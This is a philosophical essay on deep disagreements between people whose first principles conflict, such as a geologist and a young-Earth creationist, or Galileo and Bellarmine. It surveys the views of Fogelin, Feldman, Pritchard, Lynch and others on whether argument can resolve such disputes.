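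The geologist can, for example, give the creationist a reason from within scripture to be less sure that the earth is 6,000 years old. The ancient Greek translation of Genesis makes many of the patriarchs older at the birth of their sons than the standard Hebrew text does, which adds more than a thousand years to the chronology. The creationist doesn't have to trust radiometric dating to accept this point. It still leaves the creationist very far from 4.54 billion years, but a person who has had to work out which text to trust has begun to use some of the methods of ordinary historical research.

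Peter Davson-Galle objected that some of Lugg's ways of bringing people together are techniques of persuasion that don't involve giving reasons. That is a fair objection to negotiation, which Lugg includes. If two people settled on an age for the Earth halfway between 6,000 and 4.54 billion years, nobody would have any reason to believe it. But the objection doesn't hold for pointing out a conflict within someone's own sources.

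### Feldman: the evidence always recommends some attitude

Lugg thinks agreement may come eventually, while Feldman argues that a rational resolution is available at every stage. Feldman counts as evidence everything a person has that bears on a first principle, including the models and habits of thought that Fogelin mentions. The person should believe the principle if this evidence supports it, reject it if the evidence counts against it, and suspend judgment if the evidence is neutral. If two people share all their evidence, the same response is right for both of them.

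His example of the neutral case is two baseball encyclopedias that disagree about the 1955 World Series. Opening one of them first is no reason to prefer it, nor is having a bet on the result, because neither has any bearing on who won.

The example is convincing partly because both people trust both books. But the geologist and the creationist each rely on a source that the other does not trust on this subject. Feldman would tell them to discuss which source deserves trust and apply the same three options to that question.

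He considers three ways in which someone might resist:

- **Private evidence.** Perhaps each person has evidence that they can't pass on. Feldman answers that they can at least report having it, and that the report should have much the same force for the listener.
- **More than one reasonable response.** Perhaps the same evidence allows different conclusions. Feldman thinks that if both people recognised this, it would be hard to say what they still disagreed about, since neither could call the other's view a mistake.
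- **Principles beyond assessment.** Perhaps reasons do not apply to first principles at all. In that case, Feldman says, nobody is justified in thinking that their own principles are the correct ones, and everyone should suspend judgment about them.

The answer about private evidence is too quick. In Plantinga's story of the missing letter, a man remembers walking in the woods, but his colleagues have only his word for it, and he has a motive to lie. His report is therefore much weaker evidence for them than his memory is for him.

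Induction may be a principle that nobody can support without relying on it. If that puts induction beyond assessment, and we should therefore suspend judgment about it, we should also suspend judgment about whether the sun will rise tomorrow and whether any encyclopedia is reliable. Feldman's advice about the World Series would then have no basis. He can avoid this result because he does not believe that first principles are beyond assessment. But he then has to say that our evidence supports induction, which is what Hume asked somebody to show.

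Suspending judgment also seems the wrong response to a dispute about the age of the Earth. Melchior finds it highly implausible that a scientist and a creationist would resolve their dispute rationally by both giving up their views. Feldman can agree, since he never said that suspension is always the right response, and he can say that the evidence favours the scientist.

### Ending a disagreement without settling the question

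Feldman distinguishes resolving a disagreement from resolving the issue. Henderson (2020) argues in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* that this distinction lets Fogelin avoid most of Feldman's criticism. Fogelin wanted to know whether argument can bring people closer to an answer. If both sides suspend judgment, their disagreement ends, but they may be no closer to one.

She explains the point with an idea from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Each person's firm beliefs can be pictured as a list. The geologist's list includes *h*, "the Earth is billions of years old", and the creationist's includes not-*h*. To avoid assuming what the other denies, each can remove their own claim from their list. They have then reached a consensus, but all they agree on about the matter is "*h* or not-*h*", which is true whatever the Earth's age is. This consensus only prepares them for an inquiry. If they then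 look at evidence and both add *h* to their lists, they will have reached a much more useful consensus.

Henderson calls an argument productive if it adds relevant beliefs to those the two people share. Both people can suspend judgment before either has offered an argument, so their doing so does not show that arguing was productive.

Feldman says that suspending judgment is still progress, because people learn that a principle they relied on has less support than they thought. That is true, and it may make them more careful, but it is of limited use to people who have to act together. A school board whose members have all suspended judgment about the age of the Earth still has to choose a geology textbook, and suspending judgment does little to help them choose.

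Henderson also thinks that Feldman answers only one of two arguments in Fogelin's paper. Feldman takes Fogelin to mean that a special kind of proposition can't be settled by giving reasons. Scholars of argumentation more often read Fogelin as saying that some people have too little in common to argue effectively. Feldman offers no argument against this second claim, and elsewhere he seems to accept part of it. When a newspaper columnist argued against gay marriage from religious premises, Feldman objected that many readers disputed those premises, and that good arguments use shared premises where possible.

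Henderson reports several suggestions about how much common ground people need. Dana Phillips thinks that a shared commitment to the procedures of argument may be enough, even without shared beliefs. David Zarefsky discusses how people can argue from premises that only the other side accepts, as the geologist does when comparing versions of Genesis. Manfred Kraus points to an ancient practice of setting two opposed speeches side by side for an audience, which may learn something even if neither speaker gives way.

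Common ground can also be hard to find when it exists. We have never put many of our deepest convictions into words, so two people may share a principle without either being able to say so.

### When the other person is a peer

Feldman counts disagreement itself as evidence. If someone who knows as much as you do and is equally good at judging it reaches the opposite conclusion, you have some reason to think you made a mistake. Philosophers call such a person an epistemic peer. According to the *equal weight view*, which Adam Elga named and defended in 2007, you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own.

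The arithmetic is simple for a question with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose your chance of answering correctly is *a*, the other person's chance is *b*, and your errors are independent. If you give different answers, exactly one of you is right, and the probability that it is you is

a(1 − b) ÷ [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

When *a* and *b* are equal, this comes to 1/2. So even two experts who each get such questions right 90 percent of the time should become entirely unsure which of them is right when they find that they disagree.

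The formula applies to more than restaurant bills. If two peers disagree about a first principle, or about a fact because of a first principle, then on the equal weight view both should move to the same middle position. They will then have the same attitude, and the disagreement will be over. So if the equal weight view is correct, every deep disagreement between people who recognise each other as peers has a rational resolution, at least in Feldman's sense.

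The condition about peers is hard to meet, though. Suppose the geologist thinks reading Genesis is no more reliable than tossing a coin for answering questions about the distant past. She then sets *b* at 0.5. If *a* is 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 again, so she learns nothing from the creationist's opinion. The creationist can do the same calculation with the ratings reversed. Neither changes their mind, even though both have applied the equal weight view correctly.

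Elga observes that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate usually disagree about many related questions too, so each thinks the other has a poor record on the subject and is not a peer. Melchior likewise holds that someone who reasons well need not suspend judgment when an opponent who is systematically mistaken about how to reason disagrees with them.

Intelligence, honesty and care would be an odd basis for deciding whether the geologist or the creationist is right about the age of the Earth. The two could rate each other on these traits without using any of the principles in dispute, and might come out equal. But an honest and intelligent person with a bad thermometer will still report the wrong temperature, so a fair comparison would have to examine the disputed principles too.

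### Can people step back from a hinge?

Feldman assumes that people can suspend judgment about their first principles. Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, gives a reason to doubt this. Our hinge commitments are the things we are most certain of. We did not choose them, and we seldom put them into words. Ordinarily, you cannot sensibly check that you have hands by looking at them, because you are no more certain of your eyesight than of your hands. A philosopher may conclude from this that we have no rational basis for believing that we have hands, but will still act on that belief, for example when picking up a cup.

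Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be rational or irrational in holding a hinge commitment. Crispin Wright thinks so, and holds that we are *entitled* to trust our hinges even though we have no evidence for them. In a 2004 paper he held, roughly, that you may trust something an inquiry takes for granted if you have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rely on further assumptions no more secure. Trust in perception passes this test, so the geologist can rely on a mass spectrometer without first answering Hume.

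Wright's account resembles Alston's principle that practices are innocent until proven guilty. On Wright's account too, the creationist could lose an initial entitlement to trust Genesis about the age of the Earth. But if two people were entitled to opposite hinges and neither had a reason to give theirs up, both would be rational, and they could not use Wright's account to determine which of them is right.

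Pritchard thinks hinges are neither rational nor irrational, because all rational assessment takes place against the background they provide. He finds a forerunner in the nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman, who admitted that religious belief has commitments at its core that no reasons support, but said the same of every other kind of belief. Pritchard thinks Wittgenstein was working through this version of the parity argument in *On Certainty*.

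Pritchard argues that people in deep disagreements can reason their way from one hinge to another indirectly, even if reasons don't apply to hinges themselves. He holds that everyone has one overarching commitment, the *über hinge commitment*, that we are not radically mistaken in our beliefs. Our particular hinges express this commitment, and which ones we have depends on what else we believe.

He gives two examples of how a hinge can shift. "I have never been to the moon" is a hinge for most people now, but if space travel became as common as train travel, someone might reasonably wonder whether their parents had taken them there as a small child. A person who wakes up in hospital after a serious car accident may look to see whether they still have both hands. In each case, ordinary beliefs about the person's situation have changed, and evidence can now settle what used to be a hinge.

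Pritchard concludes that we should look for beliefs we share with an opponent and try to change the beliefs around their hinges, rather than attack the hinges directly. He thinks there will always be some shared beliefs. Gariazzo (2025) explains in *Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism* that Pritchard gets this idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can't understand what other people say unless we assume that most of their beliefs are ones we consider true. So if we understand people well enough to know that we disagree with them, we must already agree with them about a great deal.

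### Gariazzo's objection

Gariazzo accepts that Pritchard's method can work, but denies that it always can. He examines one of Pritchard's examples, the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine in the early seventeenth century over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bellarmine relied on a literal reading of the Bible and Galileo on his telescopes. On Pritchard's telling, Bellarmine would have changed his mind if someone had shown him the evidence we have today. Gariazzo works out what would have to be true for that to happen:

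1. Bellarmine has a hinge commitment that the Bible is a source of evidence about where the heavenly bodies are.
2. He also has a commitment to some principle of good explanation, such as preferring theories that predict more, and he puts this *above* the commitment about the Bible if the two conflict.
3. He accepts the same observations as Galileo and later astronomers.
4. Those observations, judged by the principle of good explanation, favour Galileo's view.

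The new observations bring Bellarmine's two commitments into conflict, and he gives up the one he ranks lower. The historical Bellarmine may well have met the second condition. He wrote in a 1615 letter that if someone truly demonstrated that the Earth moves, theologians would have to reconsider the biblical passages that seem to say otherwise.

A different cardinal, who puts the Bible first, would understand everything Galileo says. The two would agree about tables, weather and basic logic, and Davidson showed that people need this kind of agreement to understand each other. But nothing seen through a telescope would change the cardinal's mind, because he sides with scripture whenever it conflicts with an explanation. Gariazzo concludes that the beliefs people must share to understand one another may not be enough to settle their disagreements.

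Pritchard could reply that the second cardinal is irrational. In an earlier paper he required both sides in a deep disagreement to be truth-seekers, who respond to evidence more or less as the scientific community does. Gariazzo thinks this leads to a dilemma. If "rational" includes responding to evidence as scientists do, rational people will perhaps always be able to resolve their disagreements, but only because Pritchard has defined them that way. If it means only being coherent and open to what one regards as good reasons, which is closer to Pritchard's recent usage, the second cardinal is rational and Pritchard has not shown how to persuade him.

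This objection succeeds against the claim that *all* deep disagreements can be resolved. It also helps sort actual cases. Some creationists read Genesis literally but, like Bellarmine, would reinterpret it if the evidence became strong enough. Others are like the cardinal who puts the Bible first. Members of the Creation Research Society look more like him because they sign a statement of faith, but signing it does not show what a person would do when faced with strong contrary evidence.

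Even the second cardinal may have reasons to change his ranking. He trusts his eyes when he reads the Bible, and he may notice that he relies on good explanations whenever he works out what a difficult verse means. Gariazzo has shown that Pritchard's argument does not guarantee a route to agreement, but a particular person may still have one.

### A test case from logic

Fogelin claimed that deep disagreements exist in real life, so we should be able to find some and see whether argument makes any progress. Martin (2021) observes in *Searching for Deep Disagreement in Logic* that few philosophers have tried, and chose the dispute over whether any contradictions are true as a test case.

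Most logicians say that no contradictions are true. Dialetheists, the best known of whom is Graham Priest, say that a few are. Their favourite example is the sentence "This sentence is false." If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it says. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Dialetheists conclude that it is both true and false.

Few disagreements are about something more basic. Russell could correct Frege's theory of sets because both men rejected contradictions, but here that rule is in question. The two sides even disagree about which inferences are valid. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose A is both true and false. Since A is true, "A or B" is true for any B. Since A is false, B must be true. Dialetheists have to reject the last step, because if A can be both true and false, "A or B" can be true because of A alone,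 even when A is also false.

Martin finds that this is a deep disagreement and that the two sides can nevertheless give each other rationally compelling reasons. Both want a theory that explains the paradox without inventing special exceptions for it. If a standard logician says that the troublesome sentence is neither true nor false, a dialetheist can ask how that answer handles the sentence "This sentence is not true." A standard logician can ask dialetheists to show that ordinary mathematics survives without the inferences they have given up. Neither challenge relies on a principle that the other side rejects, and logicians on both sides have worked hard to meet them.

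This is good evidence against Fogelin's strongest claim, that argument loses its point when people disagree about underlying principles. But it is a single case, and the people in it are unusually well placed to argue with each other, because they have similar training, read the same journals, and take strange arguments seriously as part of their job. Martin also distinguishes several kinds of deep disagreement and thinks each needs its own test. And logicians still disagree about whether contradictions can be true, so a reason that someone ought to find compelling may still fail to end the dispute.

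### What is left of Fogelin's thesis

Melchior thinks philosophers should stop talking about deep disagreement. Fogelin coined the term, so there is no everyday concept for a theory to get right, as there is with knowledge or truth. Philosophers have nevertheless argued about what deep disagreement really is. Some say deep disagreements concern hinges, while others, including Michael Lynch, say they concern epistemic principles that each side can defend only with circular arguments. Melchior sees no need to choose, since both kinds of disagreement can exist. He would describe each kind separately and ask which people can resolve, and in what sense.

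He is right that the term has caused confusion. "Deep" can mean that a question is profound or that a dispute is hard to end, and often only one of these is true. The confusion comes partly from Fogelin's own paper. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two different models of deep disagreement there, which Fogelin seems to have mixed without noticing. But the term does little harm if it just means a disagreement that comes from a clash of first principles, whether or not anyone can resolve it. Ranalli also argues that irresolvability should not be part of the definition, because showing that a dispute can't be resolved takes an argument.

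Fogelin did not show that people with conflicting first principles have nothing to base an argument on. That would be true only if they shared no relevant beliefs or standards, and if Davidson is right, people who shared almost nothing could not even tell that they disagreed. The geologist and the creationist share much more than that.

Fogelin also made a more modest claim, that argument becomes impossible *to the extent* that the shared background disappears. Henderson points out that this is a matter of degree, and that Fogelin may have meant impossible in practice, not in principle. Bondy and Godden (2021), in their *Introduction* to a collection on disagreement, similarly measure depth by how far down two people have to go to find common ground. On this reading, Fogelin's thesis is very plausible. Two people who agree about instruments but disagree about one reading can settle the matter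 quickly. If they also disagree about whether instruments or scripture should be the final authority, they have much more to resolve, and may run out of patience or shared premises first.

A somewhat stronger version is also defensible. Gariazzo's conditions imply that two people can understand each other and reason carefully by their own standards, yet have no argument available that would lead them both to the same answer. Melchior calls such a disagreement subjectively irresolvable, meaning that it can't be resolved by the parties' own standards. It stays that way only while they rank their principles as they do now, and people sometimes change those rankings for good reasons.

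Fogelin worried that if we must resort to persuasion in the end, we might as well start with it. He replied that people who argue claim to rely on ground that both sides accept, and others can hold them to that claim. This is a good reason to begin with argument even when it looks unpromising, because people often can't tell how much they share until they try. The geologist could start by asking what the creationist would do if a careful measurement and a verse of Genesis gave different dates, and whether the creationist would say the same about a verse that seems to say the Earth doesn't move.

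## What happens when each side's method can be defended only by itself?

Suppose a creationist tells a geologist that a verse of Genesis should override any careful measurement that conflicts with it. Each then relies on a rule about evidence that the other rejects. The American philosopher Michael Lynch argues that neither can give the other evidence for switching, because each can defend their own method only by using it. He is right that a circular defence does not persuade someone who doubts the method. But people in real disputes like this often agree on more than their slogans suggest, and some have changed their minds.

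### Lynch's four conditions

Lynch calls a disagreement over epistemic principles deep when it meets four conditions, which Melchior quotes:

1. *Commonality*: the two people share a goal. The geologist and the creationist both want true beliefs about the Earth's past.
2. *Competition*: their principles recommend different methods for the same subject, and these methods can give incompatible answers, as they do here.
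3. *Non-arbitration*: they accept no further principle that would settle the disagreement.
4. *Mutual circularity*: each can justify their principle only with an argument that relies on it.

The dispute about the Earth meets the first two conditions and probably the fourth. Hume and Alston argued that nobody can show observation and induction to be reliable without using them. On the other side, creationists who accept the statement of faith in Answers Academy's *The Triune God* affirm that the final guide to interpreting scripture is "Scripture itself".

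The third condition is more doubtful. *How can we justify science?* (2012), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes a *New York Times* exchange between Lynch and the physicist Alan Sokal. Lynch pointed out that both sides accept observation, but nobody can travel back to observe the distant past. The blogger replies that nobody needs to, because fossils show that fish evolved before mammals. That reply relies on inference from traces, which the creationist rejects when it conflicts with Genesis.

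But Sokal noted that fundamentalists use the same principles as everyone else in most of life, such as when they serve on a jury. A juror who convicts a burglar on fingerprints and footprints infers the past from its traces. The dispute therefore meets Lynch's third condition only if the creationist also holds, as a first principle, that scripture overrides such inferences.

### Being justified and having a reason to offer

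Many philosophers think that a person can know things by using a reliable method without first showing that it is reliable. This view is a form of externalism, and Plantinga's theory of warrant is an example. On this view, if the geologist's methods are reliable, she can know how old the Earth is even though her only defence of those methods is circular.

Lynch (2010), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, accepts that externalism may answer the sceptic but argues that it doesn't help two people who openly disagree about which method to trust. Suppose Clara remembers locking the front door, and Dev says she has a terrible memory. She replies that she remembers a dozen occasions when her memory turned out to be right. If her memory is good, she may well be justified in trusting it. But Dev has no reason to accept these recollections, since they come from the memory he doubts.

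Clara and Dev can try the door, but Lynch is concerned with disagreements in which there is no check both people accept. The geologist can say that she knows the Earth's age if her methods are reliable, and the creationist can say the same about his. Both statements may be true, but neither gives the other person a reason to change their mind.

### Galileo and Bellarmine

Philosophers have often treated the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine as a real case of this kind. Richard Rorty discussed it in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). Martin Kusch explains in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism* that Rorty wanted to defend Bellarmine against the charge of being unscientific. Rorty thought the two men had different "grids" for deciding what could count as evidence about the planets. The sharp line we draw between science and religion appeared only later, so neither man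 could have appealed to it. Rorty compared their conflict to the one between Kerensky and Lenin in Russia in 1917, and held that it took "three hundred years of rhetoric" to convince us that Galileo was right.

Paul Boghossian replied in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) that Bellarmine's principles were mostly the same as ours. Bellarmine used his eyes and drew inferences, but he also held that people are justified in believing what God reveals in the Bible, including about the heavens. Boghossian then asked how Bellarmine decided when this principle should override his eyes. Bellarmine trusted them when he saw that the Sun was shining or the Moon was half full, so it would be arbitrary to distrust them about the rest of the sky.

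Boghossian thought it more charitable to suppose that Bellarmine had *derived* his trust in scripture from what he took to be ordinary evidence that God inspired it. In that case, Bellarmine and Galileo didn't disagree about first principles. They could have used shared methods to discuss whether a book that many people wrote over a long period was really the word of God.

Boghossian's account doesn't fit the historical record well. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) point out in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo* that Bellarmine did look through the telescope, although Boghossian suggests he refused. Bellarmine also consulted the Jesuit astronomers in Rome and accepted their report that Venus has a full cycle of phases, like the Moon, which indicates that it goes round the Sun. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had already proposed a system in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun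 circles a stationary Earth. Brahe's system predicted the same phases, so they could not show that the Earth moves, and Galileo did not claim to have a proof.

Galileo also believed that whatever the Bible states is true. Kusch describes how the two men treated three kinds of claim about nature that seem to contradict it:

| Claim | Galileo | Bellarmine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has demonstrated it | Read the Bible figuratively | Read the Bible figuratively |
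| Nobody could ever demonstrate it | Follow the Bible | Follow the Bible |
| Someone could demonstrate it, but nobody has yet | Wait before deciding what the Bible means | Keep the literal reading, and use the claim only as an aid to calculation |

They also disagreed about where the Earth's motion belonged in this scheme. Galileo expected further observations to prove it. Kusch thinks Bellarmine probably believed it could not be demonstrated. That view was reasonable, because astronomers had known since antiquity that incompatible models could fit the same observations.

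Vanrie and Van Dyck add that each man relied on a rule the other accepted in general. Galileo's rule was not to commit the Church to a reading of the Bible that observation and reason might one day disprove. Bellarmine's was to follow the early Church Fathers wherever they agreed about a matter of faith, as the Council of Trent had decreed in the sixteenth century. He counted everything in the Bible as a matter of faith, because of who had said it. Galileo complained that his opponents begged the question by citing biblical passages against astronomy when astronomy had put the meaning of those passages in doubt. Bellarmine could have made the same complaint about Galileo's use of astronomy to challenge the accepted reading of those passages.

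On this reading, the two men disagreed about what counted as evidence, not how to weigh it. Bellarmine denied that Galileo's observations were evidence for the Earth's motion at all, and Galileo denied that the Bible was independent evidence against it. Their shared tradition had no rule for discoveries like those made with the telescope. Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that each man extended the tradition in a different but equally rational way.

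Kusch goes further and doubts that anyone can separate Bellarmine's epistemic principles from his other beliefs. To apply a rule about "demonstration" or "literal" meaning, Bellarmine had to draw on Aristotle's philosophy and on competing schools of theology. Kusch finds it hard to imagine either Bellarmine or Galileo giving an argument that would have rationally convinced the other.

Kusch, Vanrie and Van Dyck understand Bellarmine better than Boghossian does, and they show that Bellarmine's position was not arbitrary. But their evidence also suggests that he and Galileo were closer than Rorty thought. Both accepted scripture, observation, and the rule that a passage of the Bible must be reinterpreted if a demonstration contradicts its accepted reading. Much of their disagreement was about what astronomers could ever find out.

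In 1728 James Bradley discovered that the stars shift slightly each year in a way that the Earth's motion explains, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the smaller shift that comes from seeing a star from opposite sides of the Earth's orbit. Vanrie and Van Dyck object that appealing to later astronomy is circular from Bellarmine's point of view, because it relies on Galileo's way of deciding what counts as evidence. This objection is less convincing because Bellarmine had not ruled out such evidence in advance and had conceded that a true demonstration would count. A determined follower of Bellarmine could still have insisted that the stars all move in step while the Earth stands still. The Catholic Church instead dropped Copernicus's book from its list of forbidden books in 1835, and it went on teaching that God inspired the Bible.

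### Creationists who rule out contrary evidence

Some creationists leave less room for a demonstration than Bellarmine did. The statement of faith at Answers Academy says that "no apparent, perceived, or claimed evidence" from science, history or any other field can be valid if it contradicts the clear teaching of scripture. The Evidence Is Plain (2026), a blog critical of this approach, attributes the same sentence to Answers in Genesis, a large creationist organisation. The stated reason is that fallible people with incomplete information always have to interpret the evidence.

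Some people with scientific training hold similar views. Kurt Wise earned a doctorate in palaeontology at Harvard under the evolutionist Stephen Jay Gould. In the *Texan* interview *The Earth's Age*, he says he accepts God's account of the Earth's origin because no human was there and God is the one perfect eyewitness. He told Baptist Press that he did not expect his book on the subject to convince sceptics, because accepting a young Earth is "not a decision of the mind but of the heart".

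Ian Fuller, a geologist with a doctorate from Aberystwyth, wrote in Times Higher Education that he came to question whether the Earth is old. He had become convinced that the Bible is infallible, and he thought geologists' evidence about a past they can't observe is open to interpretation.

### Creationists who changed their minds

Glenn Morton moved in the other direction. He studied physics, and as a young Christian he accepted a young Earth and a global flood before he knew any geology. He then took a job processing seismic data, which oil companies use to map buried rock. While he tried to reconcile the data with the flood, he published more than 20 items in the Creation Research Society's journal.

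In an account from 2000, Morton describes seeing at work sediment up to 30,000 feet thick, containing mountains and canyons that had eroded before later sediment buried them. A single flood would have had to deposit the rock, leave time for it to erode, and then cover it again. Partway down were sinkholes, which form when water dissolves limestone. Morton reasoned that the floodwaters would already have been saturated with limestone and could not have dissolved any more. In another version of his story, on the website No Answers in Genesis, he adds that precise measurements of how slowly the continents drift undermined most of his creationist articles.

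Morton presented these problems to a creationist conference in 1986. John Morris, of the Institute for Creation Research (ICR), replied that scripture has no meaning if the Earth is more than 10,000 years old. Morton later asked graduates of ICR's school who had gone into the oil industry whether anything the school had taught them that challenged conventional geology had turned out to be true. None of those he reached could name an example.

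By 1994 Morton had stopped believing in a young Earth. He nearly became an atheist, but a book by Alan Hayward kept him a Christian. Hayward proposed that God gave his commands on the six days of Genesis, and that carrying them out took much longer. Morton changed the details, but the idea let him believe both Genesis and the seismic data.

His account shows that a committed creationist can respond to evidence. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because he chose whom to ask and had hired several of them himself. A forum post, *Petroleum geology predictions*, quotes him as saying that the young creationists he recruited either gave up the young Earth or left the industry. Leaving may have let them keep their belief. A post on the blog GeoChristian does report that many Christian geologists the writer knows started their training as young-Earth creationists.

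Morton changed his mind about the Earth without giving up his trust in scripture. He judged the flood theory by a kind of reasoning he had always accepted, ordinary reasoning about erosion and limestone, and then reinterpreted the text. Theologians had often done the same. *The evolution of creationism* (2012), an article in a Geological Society of America journal, describes how they revised their interpretations as geology advanced, because they believed that God's works could not conflict with his word.

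### Finding a contradiction in the other side's beliefs

Morton found a conflict among things he already believed. In internal criticism, a critic tries to point out such a conflict in an opponent's beliefs. This avoids Lynch's problem because the critic relies only on what the opponent accepts.

Nichols and Penner (2019), in *Nuclear Chemistry and Medicine*, imagine a couple, Sue and Bob, who reject an old Earth for religious reasons. Doctors use radioactive substances to image a gallbladder and radioactive iodine to treat patients. Radiometric dating relies on the same nuclear chemistry as these procedures, so Nichols and Penner argue that young-Earth creationists can't accept the medicine and reject the dating.

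Sue and Bob could answer that medicine depends on how fast atoms decay now, while radiometric dating also depends on how fast they decayed long ago. According to Compelling Truth's *What is radiometric dating?*, young-Earth creationists acknowledge that many rocks contain at least hundreds of millions of years' worth of decay, but propose that it happened much faster during creation week or the flood.

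This leads to another conflict, because radioactive decay gives off heat. A kilogram of granite produces roughly a billionth of a watt, which adds up to about 16 million joules over 500 million years. Warming a kilogram of rock by one degree takes only about 1,000 joules. If all that decay happened within a year, hardly any of the heat could escape, and enough would remain to warm the granite by more than 10,000 degrees. Granite melts at around 1,000. The creationist can propose that God removed the heat by a miracle, but is then no longer explaining the rocks by natural processes and can no longer offer them as support for a young Earth.

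A contradiction shows that something in a set of beliefs is false, but not which part. A creationist who learns about the heat may give up rapid decay, the young Earth, or the assumption that God did not intervene. Internal criticism also cannot refute beliefs that are consistent, however mistaken they are. And the geologist has to be willing to answer the same kind of challenge.

A conflict closer to the creationist's own first principle may be more persuasive. Bellarmine thought the Bible clearly taught that the Sun moves round the Earth. Nearly all young-Earth creationists now read those verses as describing how things look from the ground. They may say that the verses are poetic or everyday speech, whereas Genesis is a historical narrative. But the Church Fathers didn't read the verses about the Sun that way, and most readers came to do so because of astronomy. If people can misinterpret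 rocks, they can also misinterpret Genesis. A creationist can accept this and still believe that scripture itself is never wrong.

### Does a principle meet its own standard?

Jonathan Matheson (2021) proposed a different test. As Melchior summarises it, Matheson thinks epistemic principles can support themselves, and are justified if they meet their own standards of justification. If only one of two rival principles meets its own standards, people have a reason to prefer it.

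Some principles clearly fail by their own standard. A person who says "Believe only what a laboratory experiment has confirmed" can't point to an experiment that confirmed this rule. Plantinga made the same kind of objection to classical foundationalism.

The creationist's principle does not fail so easily. If the rule is to believe whatever scripture teaches, its defenders can cite the verse in the second letter to Timothy that describes all scripture as inspired by God. The rule in the Answers Academy statement is harder to defend. It protects what scripture teaches when read by "historical-grammatical interpretation", which roughly means reading the words as the author would have meant them at the time. A creationist would have to show that the Bible itself tells people to read it this way and to prefer the result to every other kind of evidence, and the verse in Timothy does neither.

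A repaired version of the rule might pass the test, but so do Salmon's crystal gazer and the rule of expecting whatever has not happened before. We can therefore use the test to catch people who exempt their own principle from the demands they make of everyone else, but not to choose between two principles that both meet their own standards.

### Kuhn's shared values

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, from whom Rorty borrowed, argued that scientists on either side of a revolution see the world through different "paradigms". But in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a 1973 lecture, Kuhn denied that this makes the choice between theories a matter of taste. He held that scientists in different periods share at least five values. They want a theory to be accurate, to be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, to cover a wide range of phenomena,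 to be simple, and to lead to new discoveries.

People can share values such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency and still disagree. Kuhn observed that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it decades later. Copernicus's system explained some general features of planetary motion more simply, but it was not easier to calculate with, and a moving Earth conflicted with the physics of the time. Astronomers who gave different weight to simplicity and consistency could reasonably prefer different systems. As evidence accumulates, though, one theory may become better in nearly every respect, and then the weight each person gives to each value matters less.

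This describes the history of astronomy quite well. It also helps with the age of the Earth, where the theory of an old Earth scores better on accuracy, range of explanation, and fruitfulness. Morton's question to his friends was in effect about accuracy and fruitfulness, and they all knew what he meant.

A creationist can still say that consistency with accepted beliefs should include consistency with Genesis, and that this should outweigh everything else. Applying Kuhn's values would then lead back to the original disagreement. The values are less useful to someone who has already decided which theory has to be true than to people who are comparing theories about rocks.

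### Choosing methods without knowing your own

Lynch's own solution is to offer a different sort of reason instead of looking for evidence. He adapts an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. *Choosing epistemic methods a Rawlsian game* (2013) gives the rules of Lynch's version. The players choose methods for an imaginary world where schools will teach those methods and researchers will use them to evaluate work. The chosen methods will also override any others they conflict with.

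The players have to suppose that they will live in this world. They can't assume that any method is more reliable there than another, and they can't assume that they will have the methods they prefer now because of their upbringing, education or religion. Lynch thinks that self-interested players would favour methods that are:

- repeatable, so that people can use them again and again;
- adaptable to different kinds of problem;
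- public, so that other people can judge the result;
- widespread, so that people in general can use them.

Observation and experiment do well on this list. A second laboratory can date another piece of the same meteorite and publish its result even if it differs from the first. Anyone can also add up the ages in the genealogies of Genesis, but people outside the faith have no way to check that the total is the age of the Earth. The text also offers no method for answering questions it does not mention. A player who might turn out to be a Hindu would have little reason to make Genesis the final authority in schools.

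The blogger at Why Evolution Is True objects that everyone can appeal to religious dogma just as they can appeal to observation. That is true, but people who appeal to different scriptures get different answers and have no agreed way to correct one another. The blogger also doubts that philosophical arguments like Lynch's will convert any creationists. That doubt seems right, though Lynch could reply that he is trying to say what would be a good reason, whether or not it persuades anyone.

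Lagewaard (2021), in *An agonistic response to deep disagreement*, makes two more serious criticisms. The game is unrealistic because nobody chooses methods under these conditions, and restricting what counts as a public reason risks shutting out what marginalised people have to say. Lagewaard prefers a democracy that values conflict and diversity to one that aims at consensus. This approach can work in public debate, but not when a school board has to choose a textbook.

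The creationist may also refuse to play, because the rules require him to set aside something important that he believes God has told him. Lynch appeals here to the respect that people owe one another as independent judges. A creationist could accept that, and agree that public schools should teach what public methods support, and still believe that the Earth is young.

He could do this because Lynch gives a practical reason for adopting a method, not evidence that the method is reliable. Suppose some hikers agree to follow a compass because all of them can read it, while only one has hunches about which way is north. Their choice is sensible and fair, but the compass may still be faulty. Lynch acknowledges this limitation. In *After the Spade Turns* (2016), he suggests that the prospects for rational persuasion about first principles depend on whether we can make sense of *objective practical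 reasons* for holding them.

Sokal had suggested in their exchange that natural selection gave us generally reliable ways of reasoning. Lynch replied that a method's survival value is also only a practical reason for using it. That isn't quite fair to Sokal, because if reasoning in these ways helped our ancestors survive *because* it led them to true beliefs, that is evidence that it is reliable. But, like Yudkowsky's appeal to natural selection, the argument relies on induction, so it is no help to someone who doubts induction.

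### Would an unresolved dispute make relativism true?

If all these attempts fail, and the geologist and the creationist each keep a principle that the other cannot refute, some philosophers would conclude that neither principle is better. Epistemic relativism, in the form that Boghossian attacks, is the view that there are fundamentally different systems of epistemic principles and that no facts make one more correct than another.

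The conclusion does not follow, because one of the principles may be correct even if neither person can show the other which one. If a correct principle is one that leads people to true beliefs, at most one of the two is correct about the age of the Earth, since they give different ages.

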